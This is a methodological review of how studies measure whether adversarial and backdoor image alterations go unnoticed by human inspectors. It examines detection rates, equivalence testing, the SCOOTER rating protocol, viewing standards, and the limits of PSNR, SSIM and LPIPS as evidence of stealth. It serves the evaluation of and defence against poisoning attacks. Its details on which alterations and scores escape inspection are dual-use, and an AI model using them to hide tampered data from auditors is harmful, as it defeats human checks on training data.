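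In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered another explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Someone who has pressed "no" hundreds of times may press it again before realising that a target is there. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in more difficult searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Looking for a faint alteration is probably more like a difficult search.

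Suppose only the criterion changes, and WaNet's observers become cautious enough to flag just 1 per cent of untouched signs. With a d′ of 1.23, they would catch about 14 per cent of the warped signs instead of 61 per cent. M-Attack-V2's observers were already cautious, so their detection rate would fall less, from 42 to about 32 per cent at the larger budget.

The size of the effect in a real inspection is uncertain because people in search experiments know what the target looks like, while an inspector may not know what kind of alteration to expect. A low share of altered images also doesn't always make people cautious about flagging images. Zeng and colleagues' labellers flagged more clean items when 10 per cent were poisoned than M-Attack-V2's observers did when 50 per cent were altered.

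### Comparison with ordinary photo edits

People are also poor at noticing edits that aren't meant to fool a model. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale and colleagues, 2017), people judged 66 per cent of single photographs correctly. The manipulations included retouching and adding or removing objects. If people favoured neither answer, 66 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.82, slightly below the figure for M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 and well below the one for WaNet. Competent photo editing thus seems at least as hard to spot as several attacks that their authors call stealthy or imperceptible.

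Nightingale and colleagues also asked people where the manipulation was, and even those who had correctly called a photograph manipulated often couldn't locate it. The attack papers report only whether people flagged an image, so a participant who flagged a warped sign because the photograph was blurry would count as having detected the warp.

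## How can a study show that a change goes unnoticed?

Researchers can test whether people notice a change by comparing their answers to altered and untouched pictures. To show that the change goes unnoticed, researchers need evidence that any difference in the answers is too small to matter. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a study that is too small, or whose participants answer carelessly, can miss a real one.

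### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In the usual significance test, the starting assumption is that people respond to both kinds of picture in the same way, and it is rejected only if the results would be surprising were it true. With few answers, hardly any result is surprising. Suppose people flag 40 per cent of altered pictures and 20 per cent of untouched ones. With 20 answers about each kind, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 48 percentage points, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant. With 200 answers about each kind, the interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, and the difference is significant.

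*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) warns that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for the absence of an effect, and recommends an equivalence test instead. This test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a margin.

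The most common version is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". One test has to rule out that people flag altered pictures more often than untouched ones by at least the margin, and the other has to rule out the same difference in the opposite direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, both tests succeed when the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

The table applies both kinds of test to four invented studies, with a margin of 10 percentage points.

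| Answers about each kind | Altered flagged | Untouched flagged | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 20% | −3 to 43 | No | No |
| 200 | 40% | 20% | 13 to 27 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | −21 to 21 | No | No |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | −7 to 7 | No | Yes |

The two small studies support neither conclusion. A researcher using the usual test can make an attack look covert by asking fewer people, but with an equivalence test, asking fewer people makes it harder to show that the attack is covert.

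### What stAdv's 47 per cent shows

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Xiao and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk an altered picture beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The 93 workers gave 2,740 answers about 600 images and chose the altered picture 47.01 ± 1.96 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their images are "almost indistinguishable from natural images".

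They don't say what the 1.96 stands for. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be 47.01 ± 1.87, so 1.96 is probably the half-width of that interval. The interval then runs from 45.1 to 49.0 and excludes 50, so people preferred the originals slightly but significantly. If 1.96 is a standard error instead, the 95 per cent interval runs from 43.2 to 50.9 and there is no significant preference.

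Suppose the margin is 5 points either side of 50. On the first reading, the 90 per cent interval runs from 45.4 to 48.7, so the result is both significantly different from 50 and equivalent to it within the margin. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes such effects as real but too small to care about. On the second reading, the interval extends down to 43.8, so the result is neither significantly different from 50 nor equivalent to it. With a margin of 3 points, the result fails the equivalence test on both readings. Xiao and colleagues set no margin, and one chosen after seeing the result would prove little.

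The preference was small in any case. Choosing the original 53 per cent of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.11, and the upper end of the wider interval corresponds to a d′ of only 0.24.

But the workers judged which picture looked more realistic, not which one had been altered. Someone could see an obvious difference and still find both versions equally realistic, so even a score of exactly 50 per cent wouldn't show that the change was invisible. People could also prefer the altered version of some pictures and the original of others, and the two preferences would cancel out. An inspector may also look for longer than two seconds.

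Random answers push the score towards 50 per cent too. If half the answers were random, about 56 per cent of the other half must have favoured the original. Xiao and colleagues limited each worker to 50 pairs but report no check for careless answers.

### How SCOOTER tests for imperceptibility

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer a procedure that could support a claim of covertness instead of merely failing to refute it. They designed it for "unrestricted" attacks, which have no pixel budget and may recolour a wall or redraw a background. They call such an attack imperceptible if

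|average rating of altered images − average rating of original images| ≤ Δ

People rate how real or modified they think each picture is, and Δ is the largest difference in ratings that still counts as negligible. The originals come from the collection the attacker started with, so an altered ImageNet picture has to pass as an ImageNet picture, which may be blurry or badly lit, rather than as an ideal photograph. This resembles Theis's view that realism is relative to a distribution.

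Because the definition compares averages, an attack could satisfy it by making some pictures look more suspicious than their originals and others less suspicious. Even if the attack as a whole meets the definition, it may still be noticeable in particular pictures.

A study takes about 18 minutes per person and has five stages.

1. Researchers recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants must use a laptop or desktop computer, and must have reported that they speak fluent English and are not colour-blind.
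2. Participants take a colour-vision test with five pictures, four of which contain a digit. One mistake excludes them.
3. They read about common modifications, such as filters, recolouring, noise and unnaturally sharp edges. They then have to pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these examples in a photo editor, so that the check wouldn't favour the detection of any particular attack.
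4. They rate 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are untouched, 50 come from the attack under test and 6 are attention checks.
5. The researchers discard anyone who failed at least two attention checks. Three of these are grossly corrupted pictures, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

Participants know they are looking for modifications, and a leaderboard rewards correct answers, so the procedure measures what warned and motivated people notice. The instructions tell them that the pictures date from the early 2000s and that indoor photographs may have odd colours. This should make participants less likely to flag an untouched picture for looking old.

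Participants rarely see both an altered picture and its original. Each person sees a random selection from a pool of 2,966 originals, so on average fewer than one of their 50 altered pictures also appears in its original form. In Nguyen and Tran's test of WaNet, by contrast, everyone saw both versions of every traffic sign.

The analysis must account for ratings not being independent. A suspicious participant rates everything lower, and an odd-looking picture gets low ratings from everyone. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the average difference between altered and untouched pictures while accounting for how ratings vary between participants and between pictures. They then apply the two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.2 rating points.

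### Where the margin and the sample size came from

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier description of the project, explains that the researchers couldn't calculate in advance how many people they needed because nobody had established how large an effect to expect. They planned to invite 690 people per attack to rate pictures on a slider from −100 to +100. The final version has 50 people per attack and a five-point scale.

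The sample size of 50 and the margin of 0.2 both come from the first three studies, which had 61 to 74 participants each. For each study, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average ratings. The averages for untouched pictures had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.04, so the researchers judged 50 people to be enough. The widest range of averages was from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. No group in that study was more than 0.2 from the overall average, so the researchers used 0.2 as the margin.

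These simulations understate how much groups vary. Any two groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share at least 39 members, so their averages are bound to be similar. If nobody could appear twice in the same group, correcting for the overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 for groups of new people, roughly double the simulated figure.

The larger problem is that the margin reflects how much the average rating of untouched pictures varies from group to group, not what people notice. Lakens recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest important difference for people with back pain, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same. A comparable margin for pictures might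 be the rating difference at which an auditor would begin to catch a useful number of altered ones.

A margin of 0.2 is probably strict. Ratings of untouched pictures had a standard deviation of about 1.3 across the six main studies, so the margin is about 0.15 standard deviations. If we treat that as a d′ of 0.15, someone judging equal numbers of altered and untouched pictures would be right about 53 per cent of the time. Passing such a test would be strong evidence that an attack goes unnoticed, but an attack that narrowly failed could still be very hard to notice.

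### Seven attacks, none of them equivalent

The six main studies had 346 participants, who gave 17,300 ratings of untouched pictures and as many of altered ones. Of the attacks tested, SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP rework the picture with an image generator. The researchers later added a seventh study, of GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to fool models that the attacker can't access.

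| Attack | People | Average rating, altered | Average rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the seven passed the equivalence test. AdvPP did best in the main studies, but its gap was more than five times the margin. Any margin up to a full rating point would have given the same results, so the doubts about the 0.2 margin don't affect them.

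Fazlija and colleagues treat the failed equivalence tests as significant evidence that people can tell the pictures apart. In general, this inference is as wrong as treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of covertness, because a small study can fail to show either a difference or equivalence. It holds here because the p-values for the failed one-sided tests were practically 1, so tests in the opposite direction, for a gap larger than the margin, would be highly significant.

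The margin and the sample size would matter more for a subtler attack. The p-values for GA-DMI-FSA imply a standard error of about 0.2 for the gap, so the 90 per cent interval extends about 0.35 either side, and even identical averages would not have passed. The uncertainty should be smaller for a truly invisible change, since part of it probably comes from some people spotting the alterations better than others. But the simulations measured only how stable the average ratings were, not how often an invisible attack would pass. The researchers also ran no control study in which the supposedly altered pictures were untouched, so they have yet to show that SCOOTER can give a passing result.

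DiffAttack looks more conspicuous here than in the test by Shaar and colleagues, where people flagged only 43 per cent of its pictures. Part of the difference may be due to the classifier, because Fazlija and colleagues attacked a model trained to resist small changes, which may have made larger ones necessary. They acknowledge that using one classifier limits their results. They also note that NCF's and cAdv's pictures looked less altered in the papers that introduced them, though those papers may have shown their best examples.

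To check whether the results depended on this classifier, they counted how many of four other models each picture fooled, and found almost no relationship between that number and how real the picture looked. But they had made all those pictures to fool the resistant model, so the check can't show how noticeable pictures made to fool an ordinary model would be.

They also removed originals with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or visible noise. An auditor's collection would still contain such pictures, which would probably cause more false alarms and so narrow the gap between how often altered and untouched pictures are flagged.

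### How the other pictures affect the rating of a clean one

The untouched pictures came from the same pool in every study, but their average rating varied. It was between 0.92 and 1.03 in the first four studies, then fell to 0.59 alongside AdvPP's pictures, 0.72 alongside ACA's and 0.49 alongside GA-DMI-FSA's. Each study had different participants, but by chance the average ratings from groups of 50 should differ by only about 0.06.

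People also took longer in the studies of AdvPP and ACA, spending more than 8 seconds on each picture compared with 6 to 7 in the other studies. Fazlija and colleagues think that these attacks made participants examine every picture more carefully and become less certain about the real ones. This may also explain why false alarms rose when Zhao and colleagues halved the budget of M-Attack-V2.

Television engineers have measured the same kind of effect. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union's standard for viewing tests (BT.500), reports that four laboratories found that people tend to rate a picture lower when most of the other pictures have weak flaws, and higher when most have strong ones. The standard therefore warns against treating most such ratings as absolute.

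The rating of the altered pictures alone can therefore mislead. SemanticAdv's altered pictures received a higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA had a smaller gap between the ratings of unaltered and altered pictures. If participants become more suspicious, they rate both kinds lower, so the gap is a better basis for comparing studies. It isn't perfect, because ratings near the bottom of the scale have less room to fall.

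Testing several attacks in the same session, as Shaar and colleagues did, avoids some of the problem because the attacks then share the same untouched pictures and context. ITU also recommends including examples from both ends of the quality range. SCOOTER's three corrupted attention checks partly do this, but they make up less than 3 per cent of the pictures.

### Careless answers can look like covertness

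Careless participants make a real effect harder to find, which works against the researcher's claim in an ordinary study but in its favour in an equivalence study. Suppose attentive people rate altered pictures 0.3 points lower than untouched ones, so the attack should fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. If 40 per cent of participants choose ratings at random, the average gap shrinks to 0.18, which is inside the margin, and the attack would pass with enough participants.

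Liu and colleagues abandoned a trial on Mechanical Turk after 200 questionnaires because workers were guessing, even though all of them had approval rates above 95 per cent. The workers earned 50 cents per questionnaire, which would be about $20 an hour at the pace of the students who later took part, so low pay doesn't obviously explain the guessing. Without the control pairs that exposed the guessing, the answers could have suggested that people couldn't see any of the attacks.

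SCOOTER's checks exclude many participants. Of the 128 people invited to the first study, 17 failed the colour-vision test, 16 the comprehension check and 5 the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Everyone who failed the colour-vision test had reported normal colour vision, and many had never chosen "I don't see a digit". Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of them were inattentive rather than colour-blind.

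Strict checks on participants can affect the result, because the people who pass may be better than average at spotting modifications. The effect seems small here, since average ratings moved by less than 0.03 when the researchers included seven people who had identified only four of the six pairs. Additional filters for inattentive answering also made little difference. Speed was a poor sign of carelessness, because faster participants tended to do better.

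### Home screens and laboratory practice

SCOOTER asks people to set their screens to full brightness and turn off any colour filters, but nobody can check that they do. Fazlija and colleagues report that screen resolution also varied, that their participants were young, with a median age of 29, and that South Africans were overrepresented. The participants' youth may have made the test more demanding, since contrast sensitivity declines with age.

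Laboratories that follow BT.500 control viewing conditions much more closely. The standard specifies a dimly lit room, a range of screen brightness and a neutral background, with any consumer television picture processing switched off. At its basic viewing distance, about 3.2 picture heights for an ordinary high-definition screen, neighbouring pixels are a sixtieth of a degree apart, so the finest possible pattern has 30 cycles per degree. Someone at home who sits half as far away sees the same pattern at about 15 cycles per degree, where the eye is considerably more sensitive, so two participants can disagree because they sit at different distances.

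BT.500 has rules for the observers and the session as well.

- At least 15 people should take part, after tests of their eyesight and colour vision. Experimenters should call a smaller study "informal", a label that would fit the one by Shaar and colleagues, with eight people.
- A session should last no more than half an hour, which is probably less than the professional labellers in the study by Zeng and colleagues needed.
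- The first session should begin with about five practice pictures whose ratings don't count, because people's judgements need time to settle.
- The test should include pictures that are likely to expose flaws, since results from easy material don't carry over to difficult material. For adversarial noise, that would mean clear skies and plain walls.

The standard finds unreliable observers by comparing each observer's ratings with everyone else's. It rejects someone if more than 5 per cent of their ratings are far from the average and these fall above and below it in similar numbers, so an observer who is consistently harsh is kept. SCOOTER's participants see different pictures, so it can't easily use such a rule and depends on attention checks.

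A laboratory test better supports a general claim that people won't notice a change, because a flaw missed on a dim or distant screen may be obvious on a good one. An online test is more informative about people who inspect pictures on their own computers, as many real inspectors would.

BT.500's rating scales measure how good a picture looks or how annoying its flaws are, not whether viewers notice a change. A heavily altered photograph could score "excellent" on quality if its colour filter is attractive. The one method in the ITU comparison that showed no effect of context presents each picture together with its original, without telling viewers which is which, so it could help to test invisibility but not visual benignness.

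## What do measures that compare an image with its original compute?

Full-reference measures compute a single number from an image and its original. The simplest ones add up the changes in pixel values. Others compare small regions of the two images, or compare a trained neural network's responses to the two images.

Two invented alterations show how the measures differ. One is noise that moves every colour value up or down by 8 steps out of 255, the full perturbation budget usually allowed. The other is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in which every value moves by 200, enough to turn a dark square nearly white. Suppose someone adds each to a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels and to an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224.

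### Three ways to measure the size of a change

If dᵢ is the change in the i-th colour value, the three common norms are:

L0 = the number of values for which dᵢ is not 0

L2 = √(Σ dᵢ²)

L∞ = the largest |dᵢ|

All three are 0 for identical pictures and have higher values for larger changes. L∞ is the quantity that a perturbation budget limits.

L0 ignores how much each value changes, so brightening a whole picture by one step gives the highest possible L0. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* that L∞ depends only on the largest change. L2 reflects the number and size of the changes, but not where they are in the picture.

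Units vary between papers. Many programs store colour values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, which turns an L2 of 1,386 into 5.4. Some papers count changed pixels for L0 and others count changed colour values, so the patch has an L0 of either 16 or 48.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, and PSNR expresses it in decibels:

MSE = Σ dᵢ² ÷ n

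PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

where n is the number of colour values. PSNR runs from 0 dB, if every value changes by 255, to infinity for identical pictures. Halving every change adds 6 dB.

The noise has an MSE of 8² = 64 in a picture of any size, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The patch changes 16 of the 1,024 pixels in the small picture, so its MSE is 200² × 16 ÷ 1,024 = 625. In the large picture it changes 16 of 50,176 pixels, so its MSE is 12.8.

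| | Noise, 32×32 | Patch, 32×32 | Noise, 224×224 | Patch, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (colour values) | 3,072 | 48 | 150,528 | 48 |
| L2 | 443 | 1,386 | 3,104 | 1,386 |
| L∞ | 8 | 200 | 8 | 200 |
| MSE | 64 | 625 | 64 | 12.8 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 20.2 dB | 30.1 dB | 37.1 dB |

In the small picture, the patch has a much worse PSNR than the noise, but in the large picture the same patch has a much better one, because PSNR averages the error over the whole picture and the large picture has many more unchanged pixels. The two alterations would tie in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. In a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the patch would score 50.1 dB, yet a pale square on a dark coat could still be easy to see.

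PSNR also does not depend on how the changes are arranged, so a uniform brightening of 8 steps and a checkerboard of plus and minus 8 both score 30.1 dB. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, show five distorted versions of a photograph that people rated very differently, though their PSNR values are within 0.4 dB of each other.

PSNR may add little information about an attack with a fixed budget. If no value changes by more than 8 steps (a budget of 8/255), the MSE can't exceed 64, so the PSNR can't fall below 30.1 dB. The minimum is 36.1 dB for a budget of 4/255, 24.0 dB for 16/255 and 18.0 dB for 32/255. For an attack limited to 8/255, a PSNR above 30 dB is not additional evidence of covertness, because the budget already guarantees it.

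Published values are usually averages over many pictures, which can hide bad cases. An average of 35 dB might mean that every picture scores about 35, or that half score 50 and half score 20.

### SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) because two images with the same mean squared error (MSE) can differ greatly in quality. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, so a quality measure should be based on how well the altered image preserves the original's structure.

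The standard version moves a window of 11 by 11 pixels across both pictures, giving the pixels near its centre more weight. At each position, a program calculates the mean brightness μ and the standard deviation σ of each picture, along with their covariance σxy. The covariance is high when the light and dark parts of the two pictures coincide. Three terms compare the original x with the altered picture y:

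luminance = (2μxμy + C₁) ÷ (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast = (2σxσy + C₂) ÷ (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure = (σxy + C₃) ÷ (σxσy + C₃)

The window's SSIM is the product of the three terms, and the picture's SSIM is the average over all windows. It falls from 1 as the pictures become less alike, and can drop below 0, towards −1, where light and dark are swapped. The constants keep the fractions stable in very dark or very plain windows. For colour values from 0 to 255, they are C₁ = 6.5, C₂ = 58.5 and C₃ = 29.3. Wang, Bovik and colleagues call the settings used to calculate them "somewhat arbitrary".

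For example, a window of four equally weighted grey pixels might have original values of 90, 90, 110 and 110. These form a faint edge, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

Brightening every pixel by 8 gives 98, 98, 118 and 118. The standard deviation is still 10 and the pattern is the same, so contrast and structure are both 1. Only the luminance term changes:

luminance = (2 × 100 × 108 + 6.5) ÷ (100² + 108² + 6.5) = 0.997

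The SSIM is therefore 0.997.

Noise of plus and minus 8 might instead give 98, 82, 118 and 102. The mean is still 100, so luminance is 1. The standard deviation rises to 12.8, while the covariance stays at 100:

contrast = (2 × 10 × 12.8 + 58.5) ÷ (100 + 164 + 58.5) = 0.98

structure = (100 + 29.3) ÷ (10 × 12.8 + 29.3) = 0.82

The product is 0.80. Both alterations have an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB, but SSIM is much lower for the noise. The same is true of the other windows below, which all have that MSE and PSNR.

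| Original window | Altered window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 110, 110 | 98, 98, 118, 118 | Brighter by 8 | 0.997 |
| 60, 60, 140, 140 | 68, 52, 148, 132 | Noise on a strong edge | 0.98 |
| 90, 90, 110, 110 | 98, 82, 118, 102 | Noise on a faint edge | 0.80 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 108, 92, 108, 92 | Noise on a plain area | 0.48 |
| 96, 96, 104, 104 | 104, 104, 96, 96 | A very faint edge reversed | 0.29 |

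Noise lowers SSIM most in plain areas, where people also notice it most easily. SSIM's luminance term roughly follows Weber's law, under which the same change in brightness is harder to see against a brighter background. Raising the mean brightness by 8 lowers the term to 0.95 when the original mean is 20, but only to 0.999 when it is 200.

### Visible changes with a high SSIM

SSIM measures quality, and a visible change may lower quality only slightly. Wang, Bovik and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM was 0.99 for the brighter version, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. They write that the difference between the stretched version and the original is easy to see, and they regard its high score as correct because the structure is intact. An SSIM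 of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that an alteration is invisible.

Even a very large shift in brightness lowers SSIM only slightly. Moving the mean of a mid-grey window from 100 to 165 gives an SSIM of 0.89, but a PSNR of only 11.9 dB. This shift is about the typical change made by the Instagram filter in the experiment with three kinds of observer.

A small shift in position can lower these scores sharply even when the two pictures look alike. If a picture of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes with values of 90 and 110 moves sideways by one pixel, every light stripe lands on a dark one. The SSIM of a window is then −0.55 and its PSNR is 22.1 dB. This matters for attacks that warp the picture. Li, Xue and colleagues use a variant called PASS, which aligns the two pictures to correct for shifts and tilts before computing SSIM. Aligning the whole picture can't undo an uneven warp such as WaNet's.

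Like PSNR, SSIM favours small patches because it averages over the whole picture. Its 11-by-11 window has 484 positions in a 32-by-32-pixel picture and 45,796 in a 224-by-224 one. In either picture, a 4-by-4 patch away from the border overlaps 196 of these positions. Every window that misses the patch scores exactly 1, so even if all the others scored 0, the SSIM would be 0.60 for the small picture and 0.996 for the large one.

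Programs also compute SSIM in different ways. For their main test, Wang, Bovik and colleagues used only the brightness of the pictures and first averaged each block of 2 by 2 pixels into one. Suppose an alteration turns a plain grey image into a checkerboard of single pixels, alternately 8 steps lighter and 8 steps darker than the original. The averaging would erase the checkerboard and give an SSIM of 1. Without the averaging, the SSIM would be 0.48. A program that uses only brightness will not detect most of a colour change. For example, raising every red value by 20 and lowering every green value by 10 barely changes the brightness calculated by the usual formula.

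### LPIPS compares responses inside a network

Zhang, Isola and colleagues built LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) from networks trained to classify photographs (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). Such a network processes a picture in layers. At each position, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle. A program then computes LPIPS in four steps.

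1. It runs both pictures through the network and keeps the lists from several layers, five in the case of the networks AlexNet and VGG.
2. It scales each list to a length of 1.
3. At each position, it subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that feature, and adds up the squares.
4. It averages these sums over all positions in a layer, then adds the averages for the layers together.

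As a formula:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (a − b)‖²

where a and b are the two scaled lists, w is the list of weights, ⊙ multiplies item by item, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares.

Suppose a layer has one position and two features, with responses of 3 and 4 to the original. Scaled to length 1, they become 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image produces 4 and 3, the scaled values are 0.8 and 0.6, and with weights of 1 the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it produces 6 and 8, the scaled values are the same as the original's and the distance is 0. The measure therefore doesn't detect a change that strengthens all of a layer's responses at a position by the same factor, or anything the network doesn't respond to.

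The weights in LPIPS are fitted to human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel piece of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They used about 151,000 such sets to fit the weights so that the version people chose would tend to have the smaller distance. There are 1,472 weights when the network is VGG. In the most common form of LPIPS, the fitting changes only these weights and leaves the network itself unchanged.

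These choices show which of two distortions looks larger, but not whether either is visible. Fitting a measure to them therefore doesn't establish where on its scale a difference becomes visible. Zhang, Isola and colleagues also ran a same-or-different test, but they used it to check how well measures rank pairs, not to set a cut-off.

LPIPS rises from 0 as the images become less alike. Li, Xue and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives it no upper limit. The formula supports the second range because it doesn't cap the total at 1.

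### Why an LPIPS value depends on the network and the picture's size

Zhang, Isola and colleagues offer LPIPS with the networks AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet. Each network has its own features and fitted weights, so an LPIPS of 0.2 from AlexNet isn't the same amount of difference as 0.2 from VGG. Readers need to know which network produced a value to interpret it.

The size of a picture affects the result for two reasons. First, a network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so enlarging a picture turns sharp edges into gradual slopes and changes which features respond. Second, it changes the number of positions the measure averages over. In the usual implementation of AlexNet, the deepest three layers have 1 position for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, 9 for one of 64 by 64, and 169 for one of 224 by 224. A patch can therefore change everything in those layers in the smallest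 picture, but only some of the positions in the largest.

Saini and colleagues computed scores for the same set of distorted photographs at 256 pixels and at 512. The rank correlation between human ratings and LPIPS with VGG fell from 0.757 at the smaller size to 0.661 at the larger, so doubling the size changed both the photographs' LPIPS scores and their ranking.

The effect of image size on a score is hard to predict. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports LPIPS scores, computed with AlexNet, for adding a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of a picture. The average is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 by 32 pixels, and 0.107 for TinyImageNet pictures, which are 64 by 64. The square takes up a quarter of the share of a TinyImageNet picture that it does of a CIFAR-10 picture. That alone would lower the score, but the score is about six times as high. The pictures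 in the two datasets also have different subjects, so size may not be the only cause.

### Four other measures

- **MAD** ("most apparent distortion") assumes that people judge good and bad pictures differently. For faint distortions, it mainly estimates whether a viewer could detect the difference, allowing for contrast sensitivity and masking. For strong ones, it mainly compares the statistics of patterns of different sizes and orientations. It is 0 for identical pictures, and lower is better. The detection part has to assume a viewing distance.
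- **DISTS** ("deep image structure and texture similarity") also uses features from a network. According to *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024), it extends LPIPS with a measure of texture similarity based on averages over the picture. Replacing one patch of grass with another should therefore cost less than it does in LPIPS. It is 0 for identical pictures, and lower is better.
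- **TOPIQ** is a network trained on human quality ratings. It uses features related to the picture's content to decide which regions matter, then looks for distortions there. Higher scores mean better quality. The same design also has a version that needs no original.
- **CIEDE2000** gives the difference between two colours, adjusted so that equal numbers correspond to roughly equal visible differences. It is 0 for identical colours, and lower is better. To score a picture, researchers usually average it over all pixels.

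On a standard screen, changing a mid-grey pixel from 100 to 108 gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 3.0, and changing it to 92 gives about 2.9. The average over a plain grey picture is therefore almost the same for a uniform brightening of 8 steps as for grey noise that raises or lowers each pixel by 8. Like PSNR, this average ignores how the changes are arranged. The formula is meant for fairly large, uniform samples lying edge to edge under controlled lighting, so the common rule that a difference of about 1 is just noticeable may not hold for one pixel of a photograph.

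### Why a cut-off needs a source and a viewing condition

Statements such as "a PSNR above 30 dB is invisible" leave out the display, the kind of change and the observer. For example, if a viewer makes a picture four times as wide and four times as tall by repeating each pixel, PSNR stays the same, because the changed and unchanged pixels are all repeated 16 times.

An alteration's visibility can change while its PSNR stays the same. According to the estimate based on contrast sensitivity, columns 1 step above and below plain grey are visible only when enlarged, but their PSNR is 48.1 dB at either size. Noise with a lower PSNR, 30.1 dB, may go unnoticed in a busy photograph. No single PSNR value could separate visible from invisible changes in both cases.

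A cut-off would have to be supported by an experiment in which people tried to detect changes at different scores. Such an experiment might show that people with the original beside the altered picture do little better than guessing when evenly spread noise leaves the PSNR above a certain value, for photographs of a given size on a screen with a given number of pixels per degree. That result wouldn't apply to a patch or a colour filter with the same PSNR, or to people who don't have the original.

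Authors often call an alteration invisible without testing whether observers can see it. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call an attack "perceptually invisible" because its PSNR exceeds 40 dB and its SSIM rounds to 1.00, but they did not test observers. If the change is spread evenly, a PSNR of 40 dB means that pixel values typically differ by 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale. A 224-by-224-pixel image can have the same PSNR if a 4-by-4 patch differs from the original by 142 steps and the rest is unchanged.

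### How two papers from 2026 report the scores

*IU* takes its main PSNR limit, 30 dB, from earlier attack papers, where most values lie between 26 and 34 dB. This shows that 30 dB is typical of attacks that their authors call invisible, but it doesn't show that people fail to see them. *IU* compares its own attack at five PSNR settings with an older attack, Univ, whose trigger it describes as visibly intrusive.

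| Attack | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, 26 dB setting | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, 28 dB setting | 28.7 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, 30 dB setting | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, 32 dB setting | 32.4 dB | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, 34 dB setting | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 |

IU beats Univ on PSNR at every setting but, as the paper acknowledges, loses on SSIM and LPIPS at the lowest two. At the 26 dB setting, the typical change is about 28 steps for Univ and only 12 for IU, yet IU has the lower SSIM. A possible reason, based on the hand calculation, is that IU adds noise, which lowers SSIM sharply in plain areas, whereas Univ blends in a pattern that may shift whole regions together.

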